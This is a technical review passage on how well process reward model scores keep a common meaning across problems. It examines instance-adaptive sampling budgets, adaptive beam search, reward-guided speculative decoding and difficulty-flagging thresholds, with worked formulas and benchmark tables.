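If a PRM gives a score of 0.9 on a problem the generator rarely solves, a system that uses the score to set its sampling budget will stop too early. Experiments with sampling budgets therefore test whether scores mean the same thing on different problems. Park and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, using instance-adaptive scaling (IAS).

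### From a probability to a number of samples

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$. All $N$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. For at least one right solution with probability $C$, the system needs

$$(1-p)^N \le 1-C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

IAS rounds this number up and caps it, at 64 in the experiments. With $C = 0.99$, a problem with $p = 0.9$ needs 2 samples and one with $p = 0.3$ needs 13. At $p = 0.02$ the formula gives 228, so the system draws 64 and has a 73% chance of finding a correct solution instead of 99%. The cap applies whenever $p$ is below about 0.07.

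If the PRM gives 0.9 to a problem whose true probability is 0.3, the system draws two samples, and its chance of a right solution falls from 99% to 51%. Giving 0.3 to a problem whose true probability is 0.9 wastes 11 samples but doesn't lower the chance of a right solution. Small overestimates matter much less. If the PRM gives 0.4 when the true probability is 0.3, the system draws ten samples and has a 97% chance.

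An error that is the same on every problem is also easy to correct. For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the rule assigns about $4.6/p$ samples at $C = 0.99$. A PRM that doubles every small probability halves all these budgets, and raising $C$ to 0.9999 restores them. If the PRM doubles the probability on only some problems, no single value of $C$ gives the right budget for every problem.

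IAS is designed to give every problem the same chance of success, however much compute that takes, whereas the marginal-value rule is designed to solve as many problems as possible within a fixed total budget.

### Adaptive best-of-N

For best-of-N, the system must set the budget before the generator writes anything, so it uses the score of the problem alone. Park and colleagues compared budgets based on raw scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with budgets based on the 10% quantile from their fine-tuned version. The original PRM chose among the finished solutions in both cases, so only the budgets differed. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved. The last column gives the average number of samples drawn when the budget was based on recalibrated scores, as a share of 64.

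| Generator | One sample | 64 samples | IAS, raw scores | IAS, recalibrated | Budget, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 36% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |

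With raw scores, the system drew about one sample per problem, so it did no better than a single attempt. Recalibrating the scores brought it within 0.7 to 2.2 points of best-of-64. For Llama-3.1-8B, it then averaged 23 samples per problem and solved 62.2% of the problems.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from adapting the budget to the problem. Park and colleagues plot fixed budgets for each difficulty level, and IAS does assign more samples to the harder levels. But they report overall accuracy for 1 and 64 samples per problem and not for a fixed 23, which would use the same amount of compute as IAS. A fixed budget can often be made much smaller without reducing accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the same generator, CRM did no better on MATH500 with 128 solutions per problem than with 32.

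Park and colleagues conclude that calibration is crucial for adaptive scaling, but their results with two other PRMs, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, support this less well. Raw scores from these PRMs were not bunched near 1, and they led to an average of between 5 and 10 samples per problem. Raw scores gave higher accuracy with fewer samples than recalibrated scores in 14 of 24 comparisons (two PRMs, six generators and two test sets). With Math-Shepherd's PRM and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, for example, raw scores solved 84.4% of problems with 8.5% of the full budget, and recalibrated scores solved 83.5% with 10.5%.

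Ten of the 14 cases involve ReasonEval, which chooses among solutions so poorly that extra samples often make results worse. Park and colleagues rightly attribute this to the selection, not the budget rule. But the evidence that raw scores ruin the budgets comes from only one PRM, whose scores for problems without any solution steps were almost all close to 1.

### How noisy labels inflate the budget

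The recalibrated budgets are larger than they need to be, partly because Park and colleagues trained their PRM on success rates from eight rollouts. Even if the PRM learned perfectly, its 10% output would be the 10% quantile of these noisy rates, which is lower than the 10% quantile of the true success probabilities.

Suppose the PRM cannot distinguish between the prefixes in a group, and they all have the same success probability. A forecast of that probability would give the right budget. The table shows the budget that the 10% quantile of the rollout results gives instead.

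| True probability | Samples needed for 99% | Ideal 10% output | Samples assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 0.125 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 0 | 64 (cap) |

When the probability of success is below 0.25, all eight rollouts fail more than 10% of the time, so the 10% quantile is 0. At a probability of 0.2, for example, they all fail 17% of the time. More rollouts per prefix or a higher quantile would reduce this waste. Park and colleagues found that even the 90% quantile often gave reasonably high accuracy with a much smaller budget.

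### Almost no savings on AIME

On the 60 AIME problems, the recalibrated rule used between 91% and 100% of the full budget. Noisy labels can explain only part of this. The generators solve between 0.4% and 14% of these problems in a single attempt, so the rule would use many samples even if its forecasts were correct.

| Generator | Solved, 64 samples | Solved, IAS recalibrated | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
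| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |

Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for R1-Qwen-7B and rose by 7.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The budgets can't explain much of either change, because they were nearly the same as for best-of-64. Llama-3.2-1B got the full 64 samples on every problem under the rule, just as in best-of-64, yet it solved one problem with the rule and none with best-of-64. One AIME problem counts for 1.7 points, so the average change across the six generators, a loss of 1.2 points, amounts to less than one problem.

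Park and colleagues averaged the IAS results over 100 trials, which should remove most of the luck if each trial uses new solutions. But Llama-3.2-1B's average is exactly one problem in 60, which would be unlikely if every trial used new solutions. The trials probably drew from one stored pool of solutions, in which case averaging doesn't remove the luck involved in generating that pool.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the system drew 3,840 samples to solve one problem. A rule that could abstain would save most of them, but it would have to distinguish an impossible problem from one with a success probability of 0.02, which 64 samples usually solve. Eight rollouts are too few to train a PRM to make this distinction. At a probability of 0.02, all eight fail 85% of the time, so the ideal 10% and median outputs are 0 for both problems.

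### What the guarantee covers

Park and colleagues prove that, without a cap on the number of samples, best-of-N with their rule succeeds with probability at least

$$C(1-\tilde\beta) ,$$

where $\tilde\beta$ limits how often the forecast may exceed the true success probability. With $C = 0.99$ and $\tilde\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.89. The proof has two steps. With probability at least $1-\tilde\beta$, the forecast is no higher than the true probability, so the rule assigns enough samples. Given enough samples, at least one is right with probability $C$.

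The result assumes that the PRM always picks a correct solution when the samples include one. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N tests, even the best reward model fell far short of that.

The first step relies on the correction to the 10% output described earlier. That correction is a form of conformal prediction, so the guarantee doesn't extend to AIME. The guarantee doesn't fully cover new MATH problems either, because the rule scores problems with no solution steps yet, while most of the calibration data consists of partly written solutions. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the observed success rates may be noisy, whereas the theorem treats them as the true probabilities.

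The theorem also wrongly conditions the probability on the input, which would guarantee 89% on each problem. For a given problem and generator, the success probability is a single number, and the forecast is either above it or not. If the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.3, the chance of success on that problem is 51%, however good the forecasts are on other problems.

The proof supports a guarantee about the average over many problems, which can hold even if the same forecast is reliable on easy problems and much too high on hard ones.

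### Adaptive beam search

Park and colleagues' fixed beam search keeps $K = 8$ prefixes and writes $M = 8$ continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates per round. They tested two ways of reducing this number. IAS-of-M keeps all eight prefixes and varies the number of continuations, based on the lowest forecast $\hat r_{\min}$ among the prefixes:

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{K \log(1-\hat r_{\min})} \right\rceil .$$

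If the lowest forecast is 0.3, the rule calls for 13 samples in total, so each of the eight prefixes gets two continuations.

IAS-of-K always generates eight continuations per prefix but varies how many prefixes it keeps. It keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number for which $8k$ continuations are enough given the $k$-th highest forecast. Suppose the two highest forecasts are 0.40 and 0.35. Keeping one prefix provides eight continuations, but a forecast of 0.40 requires ten. Keeping two provides 16, and a forecast of 0.35 requires 11, so the search keeps two.

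Ordinary beam search uses only the ranking of forecasts within each problem, but both adaptive versions use their values. The supporting proofs assume that every continuation is a complete, independent attempt, although the search abandons most continuations before they reach an answer. IAS-of-K also relies on the highest forecasts in a large group, which are more likely to be overestimates. A forecast that is safe for 90% of prefixes may therefore not be safe for the ones the search keeps.

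A single search over 500 problems took about ten hours, so Park and colleagues ran each experiment once and applied the selection only every five steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the share of the fixed search's budget in brackets.

| Generator and test set | Fixed beam search | IAS-of-K | IAS-of-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 66.4 | 65.0 (53%) | 67.4 (67%) |
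| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 86.8 | 85.4 (53%) | 85.6 (58%) |
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 70.2 | 83.2 (36%) | 85.4 (40%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 82.8 | 84.6 (33%) | 87.4 (37%) |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME | 13.3 | 20.0 (42%) | 30.0 (52%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 13.3 | 20.0 (36%) | 31.7 (45%) |

For the first two generators, adaptive search gives about the same accuracy with a little over half the budget. The R1 results are more surprising, because IAS-of-M gained 15 points on MATH500 with R1-Llama-8B while using 40% of the budget. The fixed search was probably lowering accuracy, since best-of-64 solved 82.4% with the same generator, and better allocation is unlikely to explain such a large gain. If the PRM often discards good prefixes, giving it fewer candidates will do less damage.

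The effect is even larger with ReasonEval, the weakest selector. On the first 100 problems, R1-Llama-8B solved 35% with the fixed search, 79% with IAS-of-K and 83% with IAS-of-M. Park and colleagues used recalibrated scores throughout the beam search experiments, so these results don't show whether adaptive beam search needs recalibration.

### Budgets that allow for uncertainty

Ma and colleagues use the optimal-transport forecasts in a different budget rule. Instead of taking one cautious estimate, they take predicted quantiles $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_M$ of the success probability and choose the smallest $N$ for which the average chance of success reaches the target:

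$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-\hat p_m)^N\bigr] \ge C .$$

Suppose a problem's success probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the basic rule with $C = 0.9$ assigns four samples. These would succeed only 67% of the time, because they usually fail if the probability is 0.1. Ma and colleagues' rule assigns 16 samples.

At high targets, a single low quantile estimate can determine the budget. If one of eleven quantiles is 0, their average cannot exceed 0.91, so a target of 0.99 gives the problem the maximum budget of 64.

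Ma and colleagues varied the target $C$ from 0.5 to 0.999 and plotted accuracy against the average budget. With raw scores from the Qwen PRM, the budget hardly changed and accuracy stayed flat, so raising $C$ doesn't compensate for flaws in those scores. With the transport forecasts, the budget varied widely and accuracy rose with it. R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about 10% of the full budget, or six samples per problem.

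Best-of-N with a fixed number of samples would also produce a rising curve, and Ma and colleagues don't plot that curve. Their results show that the forecasts give usable budgets, but not that these budgets are better than giving every problem the same budget.

They also say that the method recognises AIME problems as unsolvable for Llama-3.2-1B and avoids over-sampling them. Their evidence is that accuracy stays near zero as the budget grows, which shows only that more samples didn't help. The formula actually gives the maximum of 64 samples to a problem with forecasts near zero, because no smaller number reaches the target.

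### Difficulty groups and learned allocation

Earlier methods needed less precise forecasts. In 2024, Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty by sampling 2,048 solutions and averaging a verifier's scores for their final answers. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by this average, then used some problems in each group to choose a search strategy for the others at each budget. If the verifier scored geometry too high, hard geometry problems would be grouped with easy ones and get a strategy suited to those.

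Snell and colleagues checked for this indirectly by repeating the experiment with groups based on true success rates. At small budgets, both versions nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N while using as few as a quarter of the samples. At larger budgets, the groups based on verifier scores lost some of this advantage. The five groups are broad, so a problem's average score can be off by a fair amount without moving the problem into another group. Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 samples used to estimate difficulty as part of the budget.

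Damani and colleagues' 2024 allocation method doesn't rely on a PRM's scale because it trains a predictor directly on how well the generator does. They report using up to 50% less compute without losing quality. Their coding experiment, described earlier, is still the clearest observed case of predictions failing to transfer between problems. Grouping problems with similar predictions probably helped there because errors on individual problems partly cancel within a group.

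### One cut-off for accepting a draft step

A fixed cut-off can also determine which of two models writes a step. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao et al., 2025) describes a system in which a small draft model proposes each step and a PRM scores it. The system keeps steps that score at least 0.7, and a larger model replaces the rest. On problems where the PRM scores steps too high, poor steps will pass. Scoring them too low mainly adds computation, because the larger model will replace good steps.

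Liao and colleagues prove that when the larger model may replace only a limited share of draft steps, the best cut-off depends on the problem and the steps so far. If the limit is 30%, the cut-off is the score that 70% of the possible draft steps in that position would reach. Adding 0.2 to all scores on one problem would raise the cut-off by 0.2 and change no decision. Using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 everywhere, which their theory doesn't call for, makes the system depend on scores having a common scale across problems.

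They tested this simplification by comparing the fixed cut-off of 0.7 with one tuned for each of six benchmarks. In seven of eight combinations of models, tuning raised average accuracy by less than a point. Even that may overstate the benefit, since the best of several cut-offs will look slightly better by chance. In the eighth combination, which paired two general-purpose Qwen models with a 7B PRM, tuning raised the average from 59.4% to 62.1%. Most of that gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 20.2% to 29.8%. The larger model alone reached 28.8% on GPQA, so the fixed cut-off seems to have let through many bad steps. Because the cut-off was tuned for whole benchmarks, the test doesn't check for differences between problems within a benchmark.

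Liao and colleagues also report that a threshold of 0.7 works well for four different PRMs, with average accuracies between 65.9% and 66.5%. The larger model alone reached 65.3%, so a PRM that gives low scores could send most steps to that model and still do well. Checking whether the threshold works the same way for all four would also require comparing how many steps each PRM rejected.

Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, measured how often such rejections are useless. When the larger model rewrote 70% of the steps, about 40% of all steps were rewrites that the PRM scored no higher than the draft. By the PRM's scores, more than half of the rewrites were therefore wasted. The researchers give two reasons. The PRM sometimes gives a low score to an essentially correct draft step, and on the hardest problems both models may make the same mistake.

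They propose comparing the score $s_d$ of the draft step with the score $s_t$ of the larger model's version:

$$\Delta = s_t - s_d .$$

If a PRM gives 0.85 to the draft and 0.86 to the replacement, the gain is 0.01. If it scored everything on this problem 0.3 lower, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.56. A cut-off of 0.7 would then reject the draft, but the gain would still be 0.01, because subtraction removes any constant that the PRM adds to both scores.

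Calculating $\Delta$ requires the larger model to write the step, which is the computation the system is trying to avoid. Maheswaran and colleagues therefore train a small model, the router, to predict from the draft whether the larger model would do better. They report the same accuracy in as little as half the time. But the router outputs a probability, which the system compares with the same threshold on every problem. A router that is overconfident on unfamiliar problems could therefore still cause unnecessary rewrites, although constant errors in the PRM's scores matter less than before.

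### Thresholds that flag difficult questions

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* uses PRM scores to choose which questions a small language model should learn from. A question counts as difficult if the score of the last step in the model's answer or the average score over all steps is at most 0.85, or if any earlier step scores at most 0.7. A stronger model then identifies the missing skills, and the small model trains on questions that need them. If the PRM scored one subject too low, that subject would take up too much of the training data.

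The paper checks the flags against correct answers. On MATH, the flags were right 78% of the time. A simple rule without a PRM calls a question difficult if no answer appears at least twice among five attempts. It did about as well, at 79.8%.

The paper also tests the thresholds on other competitions and concludes that the PRM generalises well. The results for AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, support this. The reported precision and recall imply that the model answered 21 questions incorrectly and that the thresholds flagged 20 of them, plus two it answered correctly.

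The AIME results don't support the claim that a threshold keeps its meaning across problems. On the 2025 problems, the reported rates imply that the thresholds flagged all 30 questions, so their 86.7% accuracy is just the share the model got wrong. On the 2024 problems, accuracy was again 86.7%, but the model got 27 of 30 wrong, so flagging every question would have been 90% accurate. High accuracy on a very hard test set is therefore weak evidence for the claim.

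Such errors may not matter much for choosing training data. The trained model's accuracy on MATH stayed between 55.1% and 56.4% across a wide range of thresholds, as long as at least one threshold was in use. The flags determine only which skills the training emphasises, so some mislabelled questions do little harm.
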